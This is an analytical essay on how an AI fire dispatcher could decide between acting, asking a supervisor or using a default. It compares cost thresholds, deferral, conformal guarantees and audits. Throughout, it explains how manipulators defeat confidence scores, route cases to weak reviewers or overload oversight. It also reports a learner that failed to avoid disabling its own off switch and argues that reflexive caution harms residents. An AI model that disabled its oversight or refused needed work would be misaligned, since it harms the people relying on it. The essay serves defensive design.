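*Q*ᵢ(*a*) is how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal *i* after action *a*, and *Q*ᵢ(nothing) is the same figure if it does nothing at this step. The scale is the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(nothing) values, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the dispatcher's auxiliary goals are to keep Crew 7 available and to keep the ladder truck available, and each has a value of 1.0 if the dispatcher does nothing. Sending the crew inside lowers the values to 0.4 and 0.8. These drops add up to a penalty of 0.8, which becomes 0.4 when divided by the scale of 2.0. Sending the crew only as far as the street lowers both values to 0.9, for a scaled penalty of 0.1.

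| | Reward | Scaled penalty | Score if λ = 0.5 | Score if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the crew inside | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Send it to the street | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dispatcher chooses the street, the most reversible useful step, when λ is 1, but sends the crew inside when λ is 0.5.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where the agent had to reach a goal without side effects such as permanently pushing a crate into a corner. Even randomly generated auxiliary goals discouraged such side effects, and as few as five were enough. But a version that learned without a model of its surroundings failed the test that required it not to disable its own off switch, because disabling the switch had only a delayed effect. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that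 the method scales to complex environments.

The agent makes a new comparison with doing nothing at every step. If it instead compared the present with a world in which it had never acted, it might rescue a vase from disposal, collect the reward, and then throw the vase away to make the two worlds match. The stepwise comparison avoids this, but it also means that doing nothing never incurs a penalty, even if people die as a result. Turner and colleagues want agents not to interfere with processes already under way. That makes sense for a conveyor belt in a factory, but it would also mean letting a fire spread.

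The paper proves that the learning procedure settles on stable values, but this does not limit harm. False input can distort both the reward and the penalty. If a manipulator convinces the dispatcher that the building is empty, the reward for sending a crew falls to zero, and doing nothing scores best at any positive λ.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, add a limit on how often harm occurs. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller AI models, and adjust λ after every decision:

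new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

Harm runs from 0 to 1, α is the harm rate the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 1%, one complete failure raises λ by as much as 99 harmless decisions lower it. In the long run, average harm stays at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

This guarantee holds up better against manipulation than the others, but a rescue service would have trouble relying on it. It limits only the average harm, and the one death a manipulator wants may not push that average above 1%. Someone also has to observe the harm and report it to the system, which is easy to neglect when the victim is a resident nobody went to help. Finally, the proof requires that enough caution eventually stops the harm. If people die when the dispatcher does nothing, raising λ can make matters worse.

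### Learning when to ask for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that must never make an irreparable mistake. Each decision *t* has a probability μₜ of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe over all its decisions. A system that is 99.9% safe on each decision has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 decisions.

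The learner can ask a mentor what to do, and its *regret* is how much less likely it is than the mentor to avoid catastrophe:

regret = Π μₜ(mentor's action) − Π μₜ(learner's action)

Plaut and colleagues first prove that if the learner asks the mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the number of decisions grows. A regret near 1 means that the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. This happens when situations vary so much that advice about one gives no clue to most of the others, so the learner has to guess in those.

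The learner can do much better if advice carries over between similar situations. Using the mentor's advice for situation *x′* in situation *x* must change the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* × ‖*x* − *x′*‖, where *L* is a constant and ‖*x* − *x′*‖ is the distance between the situations. The mentor's behaviour must also belong to a known class that a learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. The algorithm then follows an ordinary learning method, but asks for help at random intervals and whenever its situation is too far from any in which the mentor recommended the action that method proposes.

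Under these assumptions, regret and the share of decisions on which the learner asks both fall towards zero. With *n* features describing each situation, the bound on the number of questions over *T* decisions grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million decisions would allow up to 100,000 questions with one feature and about 720,000 with ten. These are upper bounds, and a real system might ask far fewer questions, but they don't show that a dispatcher handling complicated fires would soon stop needing its supervisor.

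One version of the theorem lets an adversary choose the inputs, so the guarantee formally holds under manipulation. But it compares the learner with a mentor who sees the same input. If three false calls would lead the supervisor to send a crew in, the dispatcher can make the same fatal mistake with zero regret. A manipulator can also keep the dispatcher from asking by making a dangerous fire look like a familiar one. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if there is no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the system at all.

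In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to a learner that must also achieve something and whose actions have lasting effects. They use a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to explain why this learner needs help. One untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell which is which. An unfamiliar fire may present the same problem, in which case waiting outside is as much a guess as going in.

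### When waiting also kills

Written principles for AI models often favour caution because a missed chance may return. *SIGMA* (2026) includes one such text, which states that "missed opportunities can usually be revisited while catastrophic errors cannot." *Constitutional adapters* (2026) includes the rule "If in doubt, don't." These principles are mainly about drastic actions by powerful AI systems, where this reasoning is sensible. The reasoning works badly for tasks where lives are at stake, because a missed chance usually does not return.

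A donor heart kept on ice is usable for roughly four hours. If an allocation system waits too long to resolve a doubtful dialysis entry, nobody gets the heart. Giving it to one patient denies it to everyone else on the list, so no choice is harmless to all of them. A workable default is to rank patients by the published rule and pass over anyone whose decisive entry can't be confirmed before the deadline. This makes fraud less rewarding, but a patient whose entry is true could die because a laboratory didn't confirm it in time.

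Pausing a triage system can harm patients even though the queue has no single deadline. Suppose eight patients an hour arrive at an emergency department that can treat ten. If the system stops for half an hour and nobody new is seen, four patients accumulate, and the department needs two hours to clear the backlog. A patient may deteriorate while waiting for a nurse. Staff could keep the queue moving by sorting patients by hand with a simple rule, although this would be less accurate than the AI when the AI is working well.

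In a fire, even planning for the worst case doesn't always favour waiting. Suppose the reports show that either the building is empty and the floor will kill a crew of four, or the floor is sound and six people are trapped upstairs. At worst, going in leads to four deaths and waiting leads to six, so minimising the worst case means sending the crew in.

The earlier calculations gave waiting a value of 0. This is harmless when comparing averages, because the +10 for a rescue already includes the lives it saves. In a worst-case comparison, however, the 0 leaves out the residents' deaths and makes waiting look safe. If the system does count those deaths, the manipulator can instead lure a crew inside by claiming that more people are trapped.

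When every available default could cause harm, a service can still choose one that is hard to manipulate and limit how long it lasts. For instance, if a crew is waiting on the street, the service could require the officer there to decide within two minutes whether to enter, even if the supervisor has not answered.

### Is doing nothing neutral?

The case for inaction often rests on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. The philosopher Philippa Foot illustrated this distinction with two rescues. In the first, rescuers hurrying to save five people have to leave one person elsewhere to die. In the second, they can reach the five only by running over someone trapped on the road. Most people would carry out the first rescue but not the second, although each would save five people and leave one dead.

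By this distinction, a dispatcher that sends a crew to its death does harm, while one that sends nobody only allows the fire to kill. The difference seems to matter, because a service that orders a firefighter into danger owes her a justification that it doesn't owe her for leaving her at the station.

But this doesn't make inaction neutral. James Rachels, a critic of the distinction, compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with a man who comes to do the same, finds the child already drowning, and watches. Rachels thought the second man no better than the first. Someone who disagrees can still accept that certain people have a duty to help. A fire service has taken on that duty, and residents rely on it instead of arranging another rescue.

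When the dispatcher sends nobody by default, the service is still acting. Officials who set this default for doubtful reports can foresee that some residents will die as a result. Sometimes the default even withdraws help that has already arrived. Recalling a crew as it reaches a trapped family is closer to doing harm than never sending one.

Manipulation further weakens the claim that sending nobody is neutral. If a man phones in false reports so that nobody comes, and the residents die, he has used the dispatcher's default to kill them. The service is less guilty than he is, but it is responsible for how easily he could trigger the default. It should at least investigate deaths that follow a decision to send nobody as thoroughly as it investigates firefighters' deaths, because otherwise the default will look safer than it is.

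### When the assignment endangers the person assigned

The duty to justify an order is strongest when the dispatcher picks a particular firefighter to go inside. A fire service can protect her by setting fixed limits, asking her to confirm the order, giving her the right to refuse, and naming a substitute in advance. Each of these can delay or prevent the rescue of residents.

Some limits should hold whatever the incident reports contain. The dispatcher might be barred from sending in anyone who is under 18, lacks the qualification for that type of fire, or faces a risk of death above a fixed maximum. Separate software should enforce these limits so that text in a report can't change them. The service can check age and qualifications beforehand against records that the manipulator can't edit. Risk is harder to check, because the dispatcher estimates it from reports that the manipulator may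 have written. A limit based on a protected sensor, such as no entry above a certain temperature, would be less precise but harder to manipulate.

Checking a limit takes almost no time, but the limit may rule out the only available rescue. If the only nearby crew has a certificate that expired yesterday, residents could be left without help. The service could let a commander lift the limit by radio, but a manipulator could then try to persuade the commander to lift it.

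Asking the firefighter to confirm the assignment gives her a chance to decline, and she may notice something at the building that the dispatcher missed. Her answer counts as consent only if she knows what she is agreeing to. If she goes in because of three false calls, she has agreed to risk her life to save people, not to risk it in an empty building. The request should therefore include the fact that all three calls came from one phone.

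Confirmation slows sound assignments as well as bad ones. If four firefighters take 15 seconds each, asking them in turn takes a minute, although the dispatcher could ask all of them at once during the drive. Confirmation may also achieve little if nobody wants to decline in front of colleagues, or if confirming becomes as automatic as the artillery targeter's clicks.

With a right to refuse, the crew goes in unless someone objects, whereas a service that requires confirmation keeps the crew out until it is given. A right to refuse therefore adds no delay on most calls, but it can do serious harm when someone uses it at the last moment. If one crew in 20 refuses at the door and a replacement takes eight minutes, the average delay is only 24 seconds per call, but some residents wait the full eight minutes. The right is also of little use if a firefighter risks her job by using it. And because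 a manipulator could provoke a refusal with a false warning of collapse, the crew should give its reason to the supervisor, who can check it.

Naming a substitute in advance shortens the wait. If the dispatcher sends a second crew to the street along with the first, a refusal might delay help by one minute instead of eight. But the second crew then can't answer calls from the rest of the city. Substitutes also need the same limits and the same right to refuse as the first crew. Otherwise, a manipulator who wants a particular firefighter in the building could scare off the crew ahead of him.

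When only seconds remain, the service should keep the limits and the right to refuse, since neither delays a qualified crew that is willing to go. It can do most of the confirmation earlier. At the start of a shift, each firefighter could state which kinds of entry she accepts, and the dispatcher would then have to ask her only about other kinds.

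## When should the system act, ask a person or use the default?

The AI dispatcher can act on its own assignment, ask the supervisor or use the default. If we put a number on the harm each option can cause, the best choice is the one with the lowest expected harm. That choice depends on how likely the assignment is to be wrong. Engineers have studied this problem since the 1950s, but manipulation makes most of their methods unreliable because a manipulator can change the system's estimate of the probability of error.

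### Rules for uncertain cases

The oldest method comes from machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. In the usual modern form of *Chow's rule*, an error costs 1, a correct answer costs 0 and declining to answer costs *c*. The system should decline whenever

max over *y* of P(*y* | *x*) ≤ 1 − *c*

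where P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of answer *y* given the evidence *x*. With *c* at 0.2, the system answers only if it is more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it makes no difference whether the system is 88% or 96% sure, so it only has to know which side of the limit a case is on.

*Selective classification* replaces the costs with a target error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that meaningful costs are often hard to set, for instance when an autopilot has to decide whether to disengage. Their system has a selection function *g*(*x*), which is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains, and they measure it by

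coverage = E[*g*(*x*)]

risk = E[error(*x*) × *g*(*x*)] / coverage

where error(*x*) is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The designer chooses the highest acceptable risk, and the system answers as many cases as it can within that limit. On a standard set of small photographs, the method kept the error rate below 1% while answering about 79% of cases. A dispatcher that acts alone on 800 of 1,000 assignments and gets 8 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a risk of 1%.

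*Learning to defer* also takes into account how good the person is. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, count the machine's errors on the cases it decides and the person's errors on the cases she decides:

loss = E[1(machine wrong) × 1(machine decides) + 1(person wrong) × 1(person decides)]

Here 1(...) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The loss is lowest if the machine passes a case on whenever

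max over *y* of P(*y* | *x*) ≤ P(person is right | *x*)

A machine that is only 60% sure should still decide if the person would be right half the time. Mozannar and Sontag train the machine's predictions together with its choice of who decides, so that the machine can concentrate on the cases the person finds hard.

### Thresholds for the dispatcher

Suppose the dispatcher recommends sending a crew into a building, and the default is for the crew to wait on the street. The loss, in arbitrary units, is 100 for carrying out a wrong assignment, 10 for withholding a right one, and 1 for each review. The supervisor stops 70% of wrong assignments and 5% of right ones. When the supervisor stops an assignment, the crew waits, and if the assignment was wrong, the only loss is from the review.

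If *p* is the probability that the assignment is wrong, the expected costs are:

- **Acting alone:** 100*p*.
- **Using the default:** 10(1 − *p*), because waiting is a mistake only if the assignment was right.
- **Asking the supervisor:** 1 + 0.30 × 100*p* + 0.05 × 10(1 − *p*), or 1.5 + 29.5*p*.

The dispatcher should act alone when *p* is below about 2.1%, ask when it is between 2.1% and 21.5%, and use the default above that. For example, when *p* is 5%, the expected loss is 5 for acting, about 3 for asking and 9.5 for the default.

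The service shouldn't send its most doubtful assignments to the supervisor. She lets through 30% of the wrong ones, so her mistakes do the most harm when many of the assignments she reviews are wrong. If half are wrong, asking her leads to an average loss of 16.25 per case, compared with 5 for leaving the crew on the street.

The range in which asking pays depends heavily on how many wrong assignments she stops. This table keeps the other numbers the same:

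| Wrong assignments she stops | Ask when *p* is above | Use the default when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7% | 43.6% |
| 70% | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| 45% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| 20% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| Less than 16% | Never | 9.1% |

The 45% row matches the share of harmful requests that volunteers stopped in Hossain and colleagues' study when they saw only a short description. With the best screen, they stopped about 76%. If the supervisor would stop less than 16% of harmful requests, the service should choose between acting and the default without asking the supervisor.

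Her catch rate also changes over time. Most work on learning to defer treats the person's reliability as fixed, according to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026). Their system instead uses the person's recent results to decide whether to defer, and they tested it on images, medical diagnosis and hate speech. A fire service could similarly plant test errors and recalculate the thresholds from how many its supervisors catch.

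The answer can be quite different when the dispatcher recommends sending nobody. Suppose a wrong recommendation of this kind also causes a loss of 100, but the default is to send a crew to the street, which causes a loss of only 1 if nobody needed it. Then the default is better than doing nothing once *p* exceeds about 1%. Asking the supervisor is never better than the default, because the review alone causes as much loss as an unnecessary trip. This assumes the service has a crew to spare. On a night with several large fires, the loss from an unnecessary trip could be far greater than 1.

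### Adding manipulated cases

Now suppose the dispatcher reports a *p* of 1% for a crew entry, which is accurate for honest cases. But a share *m* of the cases with that reading are manipulated, and 90% of those assignments are wrong. The true probability of error is then

0.01(1 − *m*) + 0.90*m* = 0.01 + 0.89*m*

This exceeds the 2.1% threshold when *m* is above about 1.3%, and the dispatcher should then ask the supervisor about every case for which it reports 1%. Once *m* reaches about 23%, the dispatcher should use the default for all of these cases.

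Greater confidence hardly helps. Even if the dispatcher reported a zero chance of error and was right about every honest case, asking a person would still be better once the manipulated share, *m*, exceeded about 2.4%. The dispatcher reports the same 1% chance of error for honest and manipulated cases, so it can't correct for manipulation using its own estimate, and someone else has to supply *m*.

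The relevant *m* is the share of manipulated cases among those on which the dispatcher is confident. It may well be higher than the share among all cases, because manipulators try to make the dispatcher confident. It can also vary a lot between sources. Suppose that 90% of the confident cases rest on reports from callers the service can identify, and 0.2% of these are manipulated. The other 10% rest on anonymous reports, and 5% of these are manipulated. The overall share is only 0.68%, so based on a single calculation the dispatcher would act alone on all the confident cases. Separate calculations give error probabilities of about 1.2% for the identified callers and 5.5% for the anonymous ones, so the dispatcher should act on the first group and ask about the second. The dispatcher can therefore use the source of a report in its decision even when nobody can tell which particular report is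 false.

In the example so far, the supervisor catches 70% of wrong assignments, whether they result from accidents or attacks. If she catches only 20%, asking her is the best choice only when the true probability of error is between about 7.3% and 9.5%. More realistically, she may still catch 70% of accidental errors but only 20% of manipulated ones. Then, at a reported error probability of 1%, asking is best when *m* is between about 4.5% and 10%. Below this range, wrong assignments are too rare to justify her reviews, and above it she misses so many that the crew should wait outside. Improving what she can see is therefore likely to help more than fine-tuning the threshold.

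The calculation minimises the average loss, which is a serious weakness. If someone manipulates one confident case in 10,000 to kill a particular firefighter, *m* is 0.01% and, by this calculation, the dispatcher should act alone on all confident cases, including that one. The firefighter dies, but the average loss barely changes. A service that wants to prevent such attacks also needs some fixed rules, such as requiring approval for any entry that depends on unidentified callers, and must accept that these rules will look wasteful on average.

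### Estimating the manipulated share

Nobody can determine *m* from the dispatcher's records, so the service has to audit. It would randomly select cases in which the dispatcher was confident and check each against evidence a manipulator couldn't have edited, such as the phone company's records or what the crew found at the building.

Suppose that *n* audits find no manipulation. If the true share were *m*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the share is below the 1.3% limit (1.27% before rounding), the service needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

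(1 − 0.0127)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives about 235 clean audits. This is the zero-error case of a bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv use to guarantee their error rates. If the service wants to allow for one manipulated case in the sample, it needs about 373.

These numbers assume that an audit always detects manipulation. If audits detect only half of manipulated cases, the service needs about 472 clean audits to draw the same conclusion, and if they detect a tenth, it needs about 2,360. An audit that only rereads the incident report will never detect that the report is false, so its clean results are no evidence about *m*. Before relying on its audits, a service should plant some manipulated cases and see how many the auditors find.

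The bound also requires audited and future cases to be drawn independently from the same distribution. That is reasonable for clerical errors that occur at a stable rate, but a manipulator can wait as long as he likes, so 235 clean audits from the spring don't limit what he does in the summer. Collecting that many takes almost four months at two audits a day. The service could use a rolling sample and audit more often after a change of staff, software or suppliers, but a recent clean record will always be weaker evidence against manipulation than against accidental errors.

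### Making manipulation unprofitable

Audits can also reduce *m* by making people afraid of them. Game theorists study this in the *inspection game*, where one player decides how often to check and the other decides whether to cheat. Suppose a manipulator gains *G* from a false entry and keeps it even if the service later catches him. The chance of an audit is *a*, and the penalty is *F*. Cheating doesn't pay if

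*a* × *F* > *G*

If the gain is worth €50,000 to him and the penalty is €500,000, the service has to audit more than 10% of cases. This again assumes perfect audits. If auditors recognise half of the manipulated cases they audit and identify the culprit in half of those, only a quarter of the manipulated cases they audit lead to a penalty, so the service has to audit more than 40% of cases.

The service also has to keep auditing when it finds nothing. Suppose an audit costs 1, catching a manipulated case is worth 50, and managers decide each month whether to audit. They will stop when *m* falls below 1/50, or 2%, because audits then cost more on average than they bring in. Manipulators can notice this and return, and in the standard solution of the game *m* settles at 2%. That is above the 1.3% at which the dispatcher should stop acting alone. A larger penalty doesn't lower *m*, because it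 only reduces the number of audits needed to keep manipulators indifferent. A service avoids the problem by committing in advance to a fixed audit rate and choosing the cases at random.

Deterrence works best on people who can be identified and have a job to lose, such as a transplant doctor or a clerk who edits training records. It does little against an untraceable caller or an enemy army, because the penalty in the formula is close to zero for anyone the service can't reach. Even an insider may want a particular person dead enough to accept any penalty a court could impose. For these people, the service has to make manipulation harder instead of relying on penalties.

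### Why confidence scores fail on manipulated inputs

The rules above all compare a probability with a limit, so they depend on the probability being right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate limit for each class of answer. Separate limits can help if the errors are consistent, for instance if the dispatcher always overestimates the probability that a building is empty. They are less useful when someone studies the limits and then chooses which errors to cause.

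Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) showed in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* that tiny changes to images can make an image classifier more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, without changing the answers. After one such attack, a network was more confident when it mislabeled a pair of binoculars as a tank than when it correctly labeled a real tank. In the strongest attack tested on that network, about 20% of its most confident answers were wrong. The attack also worked when the attacker knew nothing about the classifier's workings and could only query it for answers. Since accuracy didn't change, an operator who monitored accuracy would have seen nothing unusual.

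Training a system to resist attacks doesn't necessarily make its confidence more reliable. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared several such training methods on small photographs and found that some made the system harder to fool but made its confidence a worse guide to its errors. With three established methods, the system could accept only 18% to 26% of attacked images if its operator tolerated an error rate of 5%. A dispatcher with the same figures would have to pass 74% to 82% of attacked cases to the supervisor or the default, assuming someone had set its limit using attacked cases.

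Sournac and colleagues' own method trains the system to keep both its answer and its confidence stable when someone alters the image. It did better on both counts and let the system accept substantially more attacked images at the same error rate, but the system still got more than 40% of attacked images wrong. The attacks were small changes to the pixels of a photograph, and no one has shown that the method helps against a false phone call.

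The confidence score can also be too low. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that an operator can deliberately raise a system's uncertainty about chosen groups of people, which denies them service while overall performance stays strong. For example, an insider at the fire service could make the dispatcher report a *p* of 30% for every call from one district. Each crew would then wait outside, apparently following a safety rule. The paper proposes auditing the reported confidence to check that the system abstains only when it is really uncertain.

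*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two grounds for rejecting a case. In *ambiguity rejection*, the evidence doesn't settle the answer. In *novelty rejection*, the case is too unlike the examples the system learned from. A competent manipulator tries to avoid both by making the case clear and ordinary. For example, if three callers agree that a building is empty, their reports are neither ambiguous nor novel.

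Hendrickx and colleagues also describe a *separated rejector*, a filter that looks at each case before the main system does and shares no information with it. They note that such a filter often rejects less efficiently, because it can't learn from the main system's mistakes. But it may resist manipulation better, because someone who has made the dispatcher confident would still have to fool the filter. The dispatcher's filter could check only provenance: which phone each call came from, who last edited a record, and whether any protected source agrees.

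### Conformal guarantees

*Conformal prediction* seems to offer a way around bad confidence scores, because its guarantee holds even if the model is poor. The designer takes past cases with known answers and gives each true answer a score *s*(*x*, *y*) for how well it fits the evidence. He then finds the limit *q* that, say, 95% of the true answers reached. For a new case, the system returns every answer that reaches the limit:

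*C*(*x*) = { *y* : *s*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *q* }

With a small correction for sample size, this set contains the true answer at least 95% of the time. A dispatcher could act if the set contains only "occupied" or only "empty," and ask the supervisor if it contains both.

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the new case could just as well have been one of the past ones. A manipulated case isn't exchangeable, because someone designed it after the fact to get a certain result. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) states that adversarial inputs make the guarantee invalid. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks often cause a significant loss of coverage, meaning that the set contains the truth less often than promised. The three false calls push "occupied" below the limit and out of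 the set, so the dispatcher treats the one remaining answer as settled.

Monitoring overall coverage may not reveal the problem. If 1% of cases are manipulated and the set is wrong in all of them, while coverage of the rest stays at 95%, overall coverage is still about 94%.

Researchers have extended the guarantee to attacks of limited size. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* assumes that the attacker can move an input by at most a distance *r*, and returns a larger set that keeps the guarantee for any change within that distance. Jeary and colleagues calculate how a neural network can respond to such changes, which gives smaller, more useful sets than earlier methods. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, set the limit *q* using cases they had attacked themselves, and coverage stayed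 close to the target over a range of attack strengths.

These methods could help with a sensor if the service knows that nobody can shift its reading by more than a certain amount. They don't suit false reports, because changing "occupied" to "empty" alters only one word but reverses the meaning, and there is no natural measure of distance between a real call and an invented one. A service could choose an *r* large enough to include any possible report, but then the set would nearly always contain both answers, and the supervisor would get nearly every case.

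### Attacks on the choice of who decides

In learning to defer, an attacker can also change which decision-maker gets a case, without manipulating the decision-makers themselves. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) tested this on photographs in 100 categories. A separate program assigned each image to either a model or one of three simulated experts. The attacker knew that one of the experts was weak.

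| | Ordinary system | Montreuil and colleagues' robust system |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Attack that sends images to any wrong decision-maker | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack that sends images to the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

The percentages are the share of images the whole system classified correctly. The experts still judged the original images, so the attack lowered the ordinary system's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points just by sending images to the wrong place. The robust system, which is trained on the worst small change an attacker could make, recovers much of the loss. The pattern was the same for predicting house prices and finding objects in pictures.

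The robust system is 5.8 points less accurate when nobody attacks. By arithmetic, it is more accurate overall only if more than about 15% of images are under the first kind of attack, or about 10% under the second. If about 1% of a service's images were manipulated, the service would lose accuracy by using it. But this comparison counts all errors equally, and a service might accept more ordinary mistakes to prevent a few caused by attacks.

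Montreuil and colleagues suggest that an attacker might send cases to a specialist who is paid per case and shares the money with the attacker. In a fire service, an attacker might want the call to reach the least experienced supervisor, or no supervisor. We can't tell from their experiment how well the defence would work there, because they tested it only against small numerical changes to the input, with experts whose abilities were fixed and simulated. A simpler protection is to choose the supervisor without using the report's contents, for example by assigning cases in rotation.

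### Taking back control after a run of errors

The rules so far treat each assignment separately, but errors can come in clusters. An AI agent that misreads one file may base its next several actions on the mistake. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models a long task that either a person directs with AI help or an AI carries out alone. It asks when the person should step in and when she should hand the task back. In simplified form, the rate of new incidents is

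rate(*t*) = base rate + Σ φ(*t* − *t*ᵢ)

where *t*ᵢ is the time of past incident *i* and φ is a contribution that fades as the incident recedes. Yan and colleagues assume that human checking makes this contribution smaller.

Yan and colleagues looked for clustering of incidents in the records of AI coding agents. On 78 held-out sessions containing 52 incidents, a model that used the history of incidents predicted new ones better than a matched model that didn't. A second set of 9,017 decisions gave a result in the same direction. They call these analyses exploratory, and the incident labels in the first set are provisional.

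The rest of the work is a simulation. Its scores combine the quality of the work, its risks and the cost of human time, and higher scores are better. When the AI started in charge, a learned policy for switching control scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. When the person started in charge, the policy scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for leaving the person in charge throughout. The person's share of control depended on how strongly past incidents affected the rate of new ones. When the AI started in charge, the person was in control 0.9% of the time at half the normal effect, 46.4% at the normal effect and 73.6% at one and a half times the normal effect.

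The dispatcher can use the same idea to decide when to ask the supervisor. Suppose its probability of error is normally 1%, and each confirmed bad assignment adds 5 percentage points, an increase that halves every hour. After one bad assignment the probability is 6%, and it takes about two hours and ten minutes to fall back below the 2.1% threshold. During that time the dispatcher should ask the supervisor about every crew entry. If a second bad assignment follows an hour after the first, the dispatcher should keep asking for about two and three quarter hours after the second.

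This could limit a manipulator who repeats a trick during one night, if someone discovers the first success quickly. Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor learns of incidents promptly, and acknowledge that incidents would accumulate if it learned of them late. In a fire, it may take days to establish that a report was false. If the manipulator makes only a single prepared attack, there is also no earlier incident to learn from. Yan and colleagues exclude emergencies that need an immediate override, because their supervisor controls how quickly a handover tends to happen but not its exact moment.

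### Who should set the costs

Yan and colleagues' results also show that the split of control between person and AI depends heavily on assumed costs. When the AI started in charge, raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal value cut the person's share of time in control from 76.0% to 13.7%, with no change to the AI itself.

The dispatcher's thresholds are just as sensitive. A firefighters' union might set the loss from a wrong entry at 300, because it kills people whom the service ordered inside. Residents might set the loss from withholding a right assignment at 100, because they consider leaving them in a fire as bad as losing a crew. A supervisor might set the loss from each of her reviews at 5, because they take long enough to let the fire spread. The table assumes that she stops 70% of wrong assignments and 5% of right ones. The last column shows the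 manipulated share above which the dispatcher should stop acting alone on cases with a reported error probability of 1%.

| Disputed cost | Ask when *p* is above | Use the default when *p* is above | Limit on *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original costs) | 2.1% | 21.5% | 1.3% |
| Wrong entry costs 300 | 0.7% | 8.5% | Already past the threshold |
| Withholding costs 50 | 4.8% | 60.0% | 4.3% |
| Withholding costs 100 | 8.0% | 75.2% | 7.9% |
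| Review costs 5 | 7.8% | 11.4% | 7.6% |

In all five rows, the dispatcher should act alone when the probability is below 0.7% and use the default when it is above about 75%. The dispatcher should ask the supervisor in all five rows only from 8.0% to 8.5%. At 30%, the crew stays outside under the union's figures, but the case goes to the supervisor under the residents' figures. More data about fires wouldn't resolve this difference, because the two groups disagree about whose risk matters more.

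Setting a target error rate, as in selective classification, doesn't avoid the dispute over how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a service has no supervisor on duty and sends crews in only when the probability of error is below 1%. That limit is right only if a wrong entry is 99 times as bad as a withheld rescue. By choosing it, the service has, perhaps unknowingly, taken a position on the value of residents' lives.

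The company that sells the dispatcher shouldn't set the costs, since a high cost for reviews makes its product look more independent. The supervisor on duty shouldn't set them either, because she would have to weigh one group's lives against another's in seconds and has a personal reason to avoid the kind of error that people will trace to her. Even the fire chief may lean towards protecting crews, because a firefighter's death leads to an inquiry into the order, while a resident who waited too long may not lead to one. Santoro's argument that commanders and lawmakers should settle such balances in advance seems right, and Green's demand for public approval supports it. Elected officials could set the costs after hearing from firefighters and residents, publish them with the thresholds they imply, and revisit them when audits produce a new estimate of *m*.

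Publishing the thresholds tells a manipulator what probability he has to reach. This is a drawback, but someone who can query a copy of the software could find the thresholds anyway, and a service shouldn't depend on keeping them secret. The service can still keep secret which cases it will audit.

Using one figure for each kind of error is also crude, since leaving six people in a fire is worse than leaving one. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes Chow's rule with a cost *c*(*x*) that varies from case to case, and the dispatcher could likewise raise the cost of withholding with the number of people inside. But if that number comes from callers, a manipulator can raise the threshold by inventing victims. If the cost of withholding is 100 instead of 10, an entry with a 5% chance of being wrong no longer goes to the supervisor, and the crew goes straight in. The number should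 come from sources the manipulator can't easily change, such as the building's register of residents and the time of day, even though the resulting estimate of who is at home will sometimes be wrong.

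## Can the safeguards be exploited or overloaded?

Both safeguards can be exploited because they respond to doubt, which a manipulator can create as well as remove. He can make the AI dispatcher confident in a harmful order, but he can also plant a false warning so that the dispatcher holds back a crew people need. Or he can raise so many doubts at once that the supervisor can't keep up.

These problems can make each other worse. A more cautious dispatcher sends the supervisor more questions, so she answers them later or less carefully, and the default applies to any question she doesn't answer in time.

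### False warnings that stop legitimate work

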